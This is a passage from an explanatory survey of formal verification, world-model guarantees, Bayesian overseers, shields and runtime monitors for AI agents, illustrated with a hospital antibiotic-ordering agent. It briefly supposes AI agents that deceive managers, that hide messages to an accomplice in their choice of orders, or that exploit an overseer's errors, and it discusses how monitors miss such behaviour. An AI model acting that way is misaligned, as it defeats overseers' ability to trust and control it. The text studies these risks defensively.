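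The reason is that a small network can check the solution to a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be inputs that should be 0 for "false" or 1 for "true". Then ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the statement "a or not-b or c" is false, and 0 if it is true. To rule out fractions, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. With one neuron for each statement and two for each variable, the network can check a list of such statements. Proving that no input passes all the checks then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Such puzzles are the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The competition includes 100 networks built this way. Their correct answers are known in advance, so they can expose faulty verifiers.

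Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer, it can be solved in polynomial time. Its complexity with two or three is still an open question.

Feeding a network's output back in as its next input makes verification harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the problem of deciding whether such a loop, again with four neurons per layer, ever reaches a forbidden region. With a short limit on the number of rounds, the problem is still NP-complete. If the limit can be exponentially long, it becomes NEXP-complete, which means it provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. With no limit it is undecidable, because the network can then simulate any computer program. The proof stores the program's entire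 memory in the digits of a few exact numbers, so it ignores the rounding that happens on real machines.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out the single position with the highest score. In a real language model, each step takes a weighted average over many earlier words, with weights from a formula called softmax. The paper proves that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a simplified transformer accepts any input at all, or whether two of them accept the same inputs. Under standard assumptions, this requires doubly exponential time.

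The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. It can count up to $2^{2^N}$, where N grows with its size, and accept only an input that contains the whole count. For N = 6 this is already about $1.8\times10^{19}$, so a search for the shortest accepted input could take far too long to finish. The result still applies if the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed length, but it doesn't assume a limit on the length of the input. Every deployed model has such a limit, which makes exhaustive search possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens.

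In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) cite proofs that verifying softmax transformers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all of them. The proofs assume unlimited precision and inputs of any length. A model that runs on a real chip has neither, so undecidability is probably not the practical obstacle. NP-completeness isn't a complete barrier either, as the competition results show, but it means that some networks will be too hard for every tool, and nobody can promise that a particular trained network isn't one of them.

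### Properties that nobody can yet write down

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need somebody to supply the sets X and Y. For image classifiers this is easy. Let $\bar x$ be an image and ε the largest permitted change to any pixel. The usual robustness property is

$$\forall x:\;\max_i|x_i-\bar x_i|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(\bar x)$$

The formula has an exact meaning because every term refers to a number that enters or leaves the network. But it is only a proxy for what people want, since a photograph taken from a slightly different angle can differ from the original by far more than ε in every pixel.

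The text classifiers in the competition are an attempt to do the same for language. One dataset concerns the EU legal requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human when users ask. Researchers take a sentence from the dataset, produce variants with typos, changed words or different phrasing, and use a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers. They then find the smallest box that contains all the variants and use the tool to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

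This gives a theorem about the box, but a phrasing that nobody generated can fall outside it, and some points inside may correspond to a sentence with another meaning or to no sentence. The theorem also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A chatbot that reliably recognises the question could still give a false answer.

A formula for "the agent does not deceive" would have to cover more than the text the agent produces. Suppose the agent tells a manager, "No other supplier can deliver before Friday." The statement may be true, or it may be an honest mistake because a supplier's website was out of date. It is deception only if the agent had reason to think otherwise and the message was meant to mislead the manager. So the permitted set Y would have to depend on facts about suppliers and on something inside the network.

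One could try to measure the second part. Let a(x) be the network's internal activations on input x, and suppose researchers find a direction v such that v · a(x) tends to be large when the network has information that a claim is false. They could then require

$$\forall x\in X:\; v\cdot a(x)>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\text{ does not make the claim}$$

This is a proper formula about a function, provided someone can also define "makes the claim" for arbitrary text. But it replaces deception with whatever v detects, so the theorem could be true of a network that deceives people if the network also carries the information in a form that v misses. X would also have to contain every conversation in which the agent might make the claim, and nobody can describe that set by drawing small boxes around examples.

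More computing power and better algorithms help with proofs about large networks, but defining deception requires a better understanding of what happens inside them.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Understanding a network can also make proofs shorter. The small network at the start of this section computes the distance between its two inputs. Someone who notices this can see at once that y is at most 1.

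A larger network could add the outputs of 50 copies of that network, each with its own inputs. The claim to prove is that the total never exceeds 75. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 100, and each split lowers it by 1, so a tool that used only intervals and splits would need 25 splits along every branch, or about 34 million cases. Someone who recognises that the total is a sum of 50 separate distances needs only 50 one-line arguments to prove the better bound of 50.

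In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks under the name "compact proofs". They trained tiny transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and studied how the networks did it. Roughly, such a network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. Running the network on every possible input can always establish its accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already give 16.8 million inputs, and each further number multiplies this by 64. A proof that uses the mechanism only needs to bound how often attention goes to the wrong number and how reliably the copying works.

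The shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy, though a more faithful understanding of the network led to better guarantees. Much of the loss came from small irregularities in the weights that had no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each irregularity, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next, even if the actual effects mostly cancel out. Later work extended the approach to networks that had learned modular addition and similar operations. These are still toy problems, and they have a known right answer for every input, which a requirement like "does not deceive" lacks.

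Jiang and colleagues verify a program instead of a network. Their programs use C-RASP, a small language that counts symbols in a text and resembles what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program can check whether brackets match, for example, by counting opening and closing ones. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a language for embedded systems, which has good model checkers. Learning and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. But they learn the programs from examples, and existing methods for translating transformers into such programs work only for idealised transformers. A theorem about the program therefore doesn't apply to a trained transformer that performs the same task.

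Instead of requiring proof, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a network and can be corrected later. These arguments start from a presumption of independence, which treats two events as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

In the small network, for example, suppose both inputs are random and an alarm sounds only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both positive. Each is positive half of the time, so the first estimate of the alarm's probability is ½ × ½ = ¼. But $h_1$ is positive only when $x_1>x_2$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2>x_1$. Taking this into account changes the estimate to zero, which is correct.

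Heuristic arguments could be valuable for disasters that are too rare to show up in tests. If an agent leaks a record once in a billion conversations, sampling a million of them will almost certainly reveal no leaks, but an argument based on the network's structure might still give a reasonable estimate of the leak rate. Heuristic arguments also avoid the main weakness of compact proofs, which is having to assume the worst about every small irregularity.

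Heuristic arguments give up soundness. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases. Presuming that the failures are independent gives an estimate of one in a million for a joint failure. If both fail on the same unusual abbreviation, the true figure is one in a thousand, and the estimate stays wrong until somebody notices the connection. Heuristic arguments also require a formula for the disaster and a probability distribution over inputs, so they don't solve the problem of defining deception.

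### Verifying the software around the network

Much of the software around a network is ordinary code, for which formal verification has a long record. For *AI Security Priorities*, a joint agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. They describe its aim as preventing specific dangerous actions, such as a model transferring data out of a system without authorisation. The agenda discloses a conflict of interest, as one contributor co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents.

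RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres that only run trained models. The design keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods for the components that matter most. It also restricts connections, software changes and physical access. RAND considers such centres feasible with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them impractical for general use.

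The Keystone project aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. It is a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, with funding from the British research agency ARIA. Donaldson (2026), one of its leaders, points out that this task has an unusually clean specification for such a large system. A transformer computes the next token as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Let T(W, p) be that function for weights W and preceding text p. Ideally, the theorem would be

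$$\forall W\;\forall p:\;\mathrm{server}(W,p)=T(W,p)$$

This is difficult because servers use many shortcuts. With prefix caching, for instance, a server stores its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Servers also process many customers' requests together on one graphics processor. A mistake in either could let details of one hospital's patients influence another customer's answer. Donaldson stresses that failures of isolation could be very serious now that businesses, governments and the public depend on these systems.

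The theorem's equals sign also needs care because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 1. A server that groups requests differently over time may therefore compute slightly different scores for the same text. The theorem has to fix the order of operations or state how large a difference is acceptable.

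With a proof of this kind, the hospital's managers would know that the server computes the same function in daily use as in any tests the hospital ran beforehand, as long as it loads the same weights. The specification is also short enough for people to examine closely.

However, the theorem guarantees nothing about the model's aims, because it holds for all weights W, including weights that somebody has deliberately trained to deceive. If the weights lead the agent to buy all 100 packs of the antibiotic and tell the manager that no other hospital needs them, a verified server will compute that order and message correctly.

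## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

The hospital could check the order instead of the network. Buying all 100 packs has the same consequences whether an honest model or a deceptive one proposed it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the system or its output satisfies the specification according to the world model.

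One reason to model the surroundings is that they may be simpler than the network. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the same is true in other areas, although they call this an empirical question.

They grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
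|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written limits for narrow properties (level 3) | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (levels 4 and 5) | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

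A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it hasn't covered yet. The hospital's stock limit needs a world model, but its approval rule doesn't.

### One order, from plan to certificate

Suppose the hospital has 45 packs of the antibiotic, and the agent proposes to order 50 more from the cheapest supplier. The managers accept at most a 1% chance that the drug runs out in the next 14 days, a limit that can be expressed in the probabilistic temporal logic described earlier. According to the world model, the wards use at most five packs a day, and the delivery has at most a 0.4% chance of taking longer than eight days.

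After eight days, the wards have used at most 40 packs, so at least five remain. If the delivery has arrived by then, the hospital has had 95 packs in total, and the wards can use at most 70 in two weeks. The drug can therefore run out only if the delivery takes longer than eight days. The verifier issues a certificate with this argument and its assumptions, and the order can go out once it also satisfies the other limits.

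Now suppose the hospital has only 20 packs, which could be gone after four days, and the model gives a 6% chance that the delivery takes longer than three days. The wards might use far fewer than five packs a day, but the verifier can't rule out the worst case, so it rejects the proposal. The agent can then propose a more expensive supplier with a warehouse nearby.

Ordering nothing is also dangerous, so a refusal alone is not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system in such cases. For the hospital, this could be a standing order with its most reliable supplier.

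The world model allows any daily use from zero to five packs rather than predicting what the doctors will do, and the verifier has to cover that whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way in general, since an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible to build. The check doesn't depend on which AI system wrote the plan, so the hospital could replace its agent and keep the model and the specification. The work of building them would then serve many systems.

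But an order for all 100 packs would also pass this check. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and this specification contains nothing about other hospitals.

The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for this. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong on any given day, it stays right for n days with a probability of at least

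$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001 and n = 14, this is about 98.6%. The real chance of running out could then be as high as 0.4% + 1.4% = 1.8%, so the order for 50 packs would no longer pass. It would pass only if the model were wrong on at most about one day in 2,300, and the hospital has records for only 1,800 days.

Shortening the period to a week helps. With 45 packs in stock, the drug can't run out that soon according to the model, so only the 0.7% allowance for a wrong model remains, and the order passes. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited time and then checking it again. However, the weekly allowances add up. Over a year, the chance that the model is wrong on at least one day could be as high as 31%, although a wrong model doesn't necessarily lead to a stock-out. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare the model with what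 happens, so that the backup can take over when the two diverge.

### When several models fit the records

The hospital could use several models instead of one and weight each by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose three models assign different risks to the same order.

| Model | Weight | Chance that the drug runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deliveries | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Port delays | 0.29 | 0.01 |
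| Failing supplier | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is

$$0.70\times0.001+0.29\times0.01+0.01\times0.2=0.0056$$

This is below 1%, so the order passes. If the verifier uses the worst case over all three models, the risk is 20% and the order fails. If it ignores models with a weight below 5%, the worst remaining risk is exactly 1% and the order passes. The evidence is the same in each case, so somebody has to decide how much an unlikely model that predicts a high risk should count.

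New evidence can bring the three methods into agreement. Suppose a delivery arrives more than a week late, which had a probability of 1% under normal deliveries, 5% under port delays and 40% with a failing supplier. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives new weights of about 0.27, 0.57 and 0.16. The average risk of the same order rises to 3.7%, and all three methods now reject it.

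In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied an overseer that estimates the chance of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They worked out when this rule protects people from the true risk, even though nobody knows which model, or "theory" in their terms, is true.

Their simpler result assumes the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. The overseer multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted risk and selects the theory with the largest product. In the table, the products are 0.0007, 0.0029 and 0.002, so it selects port delays and uses a risk of 1%. After enough observations, the selected theory's risk is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed. If the supplier is failing, the hospital doesn't have enough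 yet, because the overseer is using 1% when the true risk is 20%.

The stronger result also covers data that change over time or depend on the agent's own actions. The overseer ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. It then uses the highest risk that any of these theories predicts. With α = 0.05, it drops the failing supplier, just as the 5% rule did. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ the weight it had before any data came in. If

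$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the overseer never underestimates the true risk of any action at any time.

The proof relies on the true theory rarely looking very implausible. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of its weight ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is larger than α. Because all the weights add up to 1, this is enough for the overseer to keep the true theory, so the highest risk on its list is at least as high as the true risk.

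These conditions are strict for the hospital. If the three models started with equal weights, α = 0.05 satisfies the condition only for δ above 0.15, so the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 85%. For 99%, α has to be below 0.0033. With α that low, the overseer keeps the failing supplier on its list and refuses the order. If the true model started with a weight below 5%, the rule with α = 0.05 gives no guarantee. If the true model isn't on the list, no α gives one.

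More candidate theories make the overseer more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten levers and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. The overseer starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the overseer refused almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, the overseer performed about as well as one that used the plain average, but the theorem guarantees little or nothing at those values.

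Another difficulty is that the overseer learns about harm from records. "The drug ran out" and "the software recorded that the drug ran out" fit the data equally well while the software works. With a small enough α, the overseer keeps both theories and could refuse the first plan that would interfere with the records, provided that such interference also counts as harm under the theory about real stock-outs. Bengio and colleagues leave several other problems open, including how to calculate the weights for realistic theories. A neural network would probably have to approximate the weights, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

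Yoshua Bengio's later work is about building an overseer that people could trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, with firm guarantees only in the limit of ever more computing power. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then considered whether such a predictor could itself become dangerous, for example by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, so it gets no direct push towards such a pattern. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that

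$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

To define R, the paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but doesn't measure either for a real system.

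This guarantee is also weaker than the 2024 bound in one respect, because it is relative to what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data. For the order in the table, a perfectly honest predictor would report the average, 0.56%, and the order would go out even if the supplier was about to fail. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one safeguard within a larger system. That system compares predicted harms with fixed thresholds before it permits an action such as installing a software patch.

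### Dickson's objections and the replies

The 2024 bound requires the true theory to be on the list, and critics doubt that anyone could write that theory down. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that strong proofs won't be available for most of the AI threats people worry about. Two co-authors of the proposal responded, Nora Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and Steve Omohundro in a long comment.

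Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs only a sound overapproximation, a model that may include impossible events but leaves out nothing that can happen. "The wards use at most five packs a day" is one example, since it can be true without being exact. For a virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could let it into human cells by interacting with a protein on their surface. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. In Omohundro's simpler version,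 a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing else.

Both replies avoid the simulation by proving less. Ammann's check covers infection but not DNA inserted directly into human cells, which Dickson had also mentioned. Omohundro's proof is about a machine, and the board still has to judge which sequences are safe. Accepting these weaker proofs seems worthwhile where a list is practical, and the hospital could use a list of approved suppliers. But an overapproximation is useful only if it is both true and reasonably tight. A limit of five packs a day may not hold in an epidemic, while a limit of 500 would be safe but would make the verifier refuse every order.

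Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author the proposal, doubts that anyone can achieve both. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument isn't convincing. An attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody can interpret. And an agent can cause harm by accident,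 such as by letting a drug run out, without having an accurate world model.

Dickson next objects that even a perfect model needs accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that complete starting data matter for exact predictions but not for bounds. She is right in the hospital case, because the verifier needs the number of packs on the shelf but no data on each patient's health.

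The probabilities are harder to support with data than the starting conditions. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.4% of deliveries take longer than eight days, the hospital would need records of about 750 deliveries, none of them that late. Ordering once a week for five years would give it only 260 deliveries.

The third objection is that strong proofs about physical effects have no precedent. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash either. Dickson argues that if such proofs were practical, we would have examples by now, because they would be so valuable.

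Ammann says there are options between complete certainty and mere estimates. One can prove a bound, for instance that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating, or prove that an estimate approaches the right value with more computation. She lists passenger aviation and railways among the areas where the approach is already useful or soon will be. Omohundro adds that every engineering discipline uses simplified models of the world, as when chip designers follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip behaves.

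They are right that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, which Dickson attributes to it. But a bound proved from an estimated delivery time is still an estimate of what real suppliers will do. The chip rules and the aviation models rest on decades of measurements of things that behave much the same way each time. Dickson's point about precedent therefore holds for environments that include people, markets or opponents. Omohundro also argues that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any flaw in a system without a proof. If so, we have a strong reason to want such proofs, but that doesn't show they are possible.

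Dickson also expected AI to help substantially only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He accepted that AI would help write proofs, as it now does on an enormous scale, but had doubts about its help with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft these and look for counterexamples, while people review the results. The proofs about software libraries and Python don't settle this disagreement, because in those cases the model could be compared with the actual program or language.

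Finally, he asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures, and accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware. The problem is serious for someone using a chatbot over the internet but much smaller for a hospital that runs the verifier on its own server.

An untrusted agent could also hide messages in acceptable plans. If 1,024 different orders would all pass, the agent's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, perhaps to an accomplice at the supplier. Ammann proposes proving that the solution is unique as well as correct. The hospital could accept only the cheapest order that passes, with a fixed rule for ties. The agent could then either propose that order or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

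Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the broadest claims, but a weaker one of the hospital's verifier, which would be useful even if it only checked orders.

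### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research agency, has been trying to put the proposal into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. David Dalrymple, the proposal's joint lead author, was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect.

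In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. The money would have paid for a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities the method needs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the required capabilities would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

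Ammann, who has since become programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to tools, including a common mathematical language for world models, a database in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once, and ways for people to review specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Physical systems are to follow as the tools mature.

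Ammann also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. This is a political judgement, since governments could decline to require even gatekeepers that work well.

The cancelled strand doesn't count against formal guarantees either. ARIA stopped funding AI capabilities because companies were producing them faster than it had expected. The cancellation is evidence that AI can do more of the labour, which Dickson had partly conceded. The turn to cybersecurity fits his view better, because a model of a program can match the program very closely, while a model of a supply chain has to include lorries, strikes and bankruptcies. But Ammann also chose cybersecurity because AI is making attacks more dangerous, so the choice doesn't show that ARIA tried physical systems and failed.

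Her list of possible later applications includes supply chains for vaccines and drugs. A team could test what she and Dickson disagree about by building a verifier for hospital orders and checking whether bounds such as "at most five packs a day" stay true for years and still let most sensible orders through.

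## Checking actions while the system runs

An agent that orders medicine every day can run into a shortage through a series of decisions that each looked acceptable. Each decision must therefore leave the agent a safe option the next day, however much the wards use in the meantime. A shield is a component that blocks any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of preventing a violation. Engineers compute it from the specification before the agent starts work. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields for control software in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error.

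### Computing a shield

Suppose the wards use one or two packs of a drug each day, and an order of two packs arrives after the day's use. The limit is that the wards always get what they need.

The computation first turns the limit into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and enters a "failed" state as soon as the run breaks the limit. The stock limit needs only two states, "fine" and "failed". The approval limit would also need the two-setting memory from the section on logic.

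The next component is an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen without giving probabilities. If the stock is s one morning, it is s − u + 2a the next, where u is the day's use (1 or 2) and a is 1 if the agent orders and 0 if it doesn't. The program then pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model. The resulting graph defines a game in which the agent chooses a and the environment chooses the worst u for the agent that the model allows.

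To solve the game, let $W_0$ contain every stock level at which the run hasn't failed yet. The program repeatedly removes the levels from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \exists a\;\forall u,\ \text{the next state is in } W_k\,\}$$

The first round removes stocks of 0 and 1, because the wards may need two packs that day and any order would arrive too late. The second round removes nothing, so the computation stops. The final set W contains every stock of 2 or more packs, and the shield allows an action only if every possible result is in W.

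| Packs in the morning | Next morning, with an order | Next morning, without one | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | must order |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | must order |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | may choose |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | may choose |

The calculation becomes more useful when actions take time to have an effect. If deliveries take one day longer, the model must also record whether an order is on its way. The hospital then needs at least two packs if a delivery is coming and four if not. An agent with four packs and no delivery coming must order at once. If it waits a day, the wards could empty the shelf by the third morning, and the delivery would not arrive until that evening. So the shield intervenes while the shelf still holds two days' supply.

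Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar example, a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. It holds 100 litres, the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield, derived from a game with 602 states, prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres.

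The shield provably prevents every violation in any environment that fits the model. It also provably interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Neither proof depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

If the wards use three packs one day, the model was wrong and the guarantee ends. In this construction, the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield allows every action. The hospital would then need the backup system from the previous section.

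Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the Atari game Seaquest and robots in small grid worlds. The shields for the car, the tank and the grid worlds took at most about two seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. These agents were tiny by current standards, and they worked in settings that a small, accurate model could describe.

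The shield also has to stay in place after training. When it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent may get the reward for the safe action and never learn to avoid the unsafe one.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, even a very unlikely one. Real suppliers sometimes fail, so a shield based on a realistic model might leave the agent with no permitted action. Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk below a limit, such as 1%, and never interfere with an agent that already meets it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield exists in general.

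Their counterexample can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flu outbreak this winter and a 1% chance of a storm, but never both. In either case, the agent can choose a cheap option that will certainly cause a stock-out or an expensive one that prevents it. An agent that would choose the cheap option only in an outbreak, or only in a storm, has a total risk of 1%, which is acceptable. An agent that would choose it in both cases has a total risk of 2%.

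If an outbreak happens and the agent chooses the cheap option, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in a storm. Allowing the cheap option in both cases permits a risk of 2%, while blocking it in either case interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Earlier probabilistic shields blocked an action only if it was much riskier than the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that total risk stays within the limit, because several small permitted risks can add up. They propose shields that make different assumptions about how the agent would behave in situations the shield doesn't observe. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour possible, and in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour and blocks only a few clearly dangerous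 actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

A shield can also follow a rule set in advance, such as allowing the cheap option in an outbreak but never in a storm. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from logs of past decisions. These shields always keep the risk within the limit and allow much more than the pessimistic ones, but they may need very large logs. The hospital's managers would probably want to choose the rule themselves, since it determines in which emergency patients may go without the drug.

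*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other work that extends shields to agents that see only part of their surroundings, to groups of agents and to unknown dynamics.

For quantities that change continuously, such as temperature or speed, control engineers use control barrier functions. They choose a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative elsewhere, and require at every moment that

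$$\frac{d}{dt}h(x)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

where α is a positive constant. For a vaccine fridge that must not get warmer than 8 °C, h could be 8 minus the temperature. With α = 0.5 per hour, the temperature may rise by 2 °C an hour at 4 °C, by 0.5 °C an hour at 7 °C and not at all at 8 °C, so it never crosses the limit. A filter passes on the controller's command if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. This requires a cooling unit strong enough to meet the condition at every permitted temperature, even on a hot day. Finding a function h for which this is true corresponds to computing the set W. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that combines barrier functions with learning agents.

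### Rule monitors for language-model agents

A monitor that checks each action just before it happens is enough to enforce the hospital's approval and privacy limits, provided it recognises violations correctly. This doesn't require solving a game, because the agent can always comply by doing nothing.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the approval limit would be triggered when the agent is about to send an order, check whether the price is above £10,000, and if so ask a manager. Conditions can refer to the user's request, the run so far and the planned action. The monitor acts before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished. It can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a fixed action instead or have the language model reconsider.

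In one test, a coding agent received risky requests in 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333. Of the 89 they missed, 58 were in two categories where inspection showed the programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Outside those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the others they missed could leak information through side channels such as timing. About one in six of the flagged programs were harmless.

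Without the rules, the agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task. When a rule requires asking a manager, the agent must also wait for the answer.

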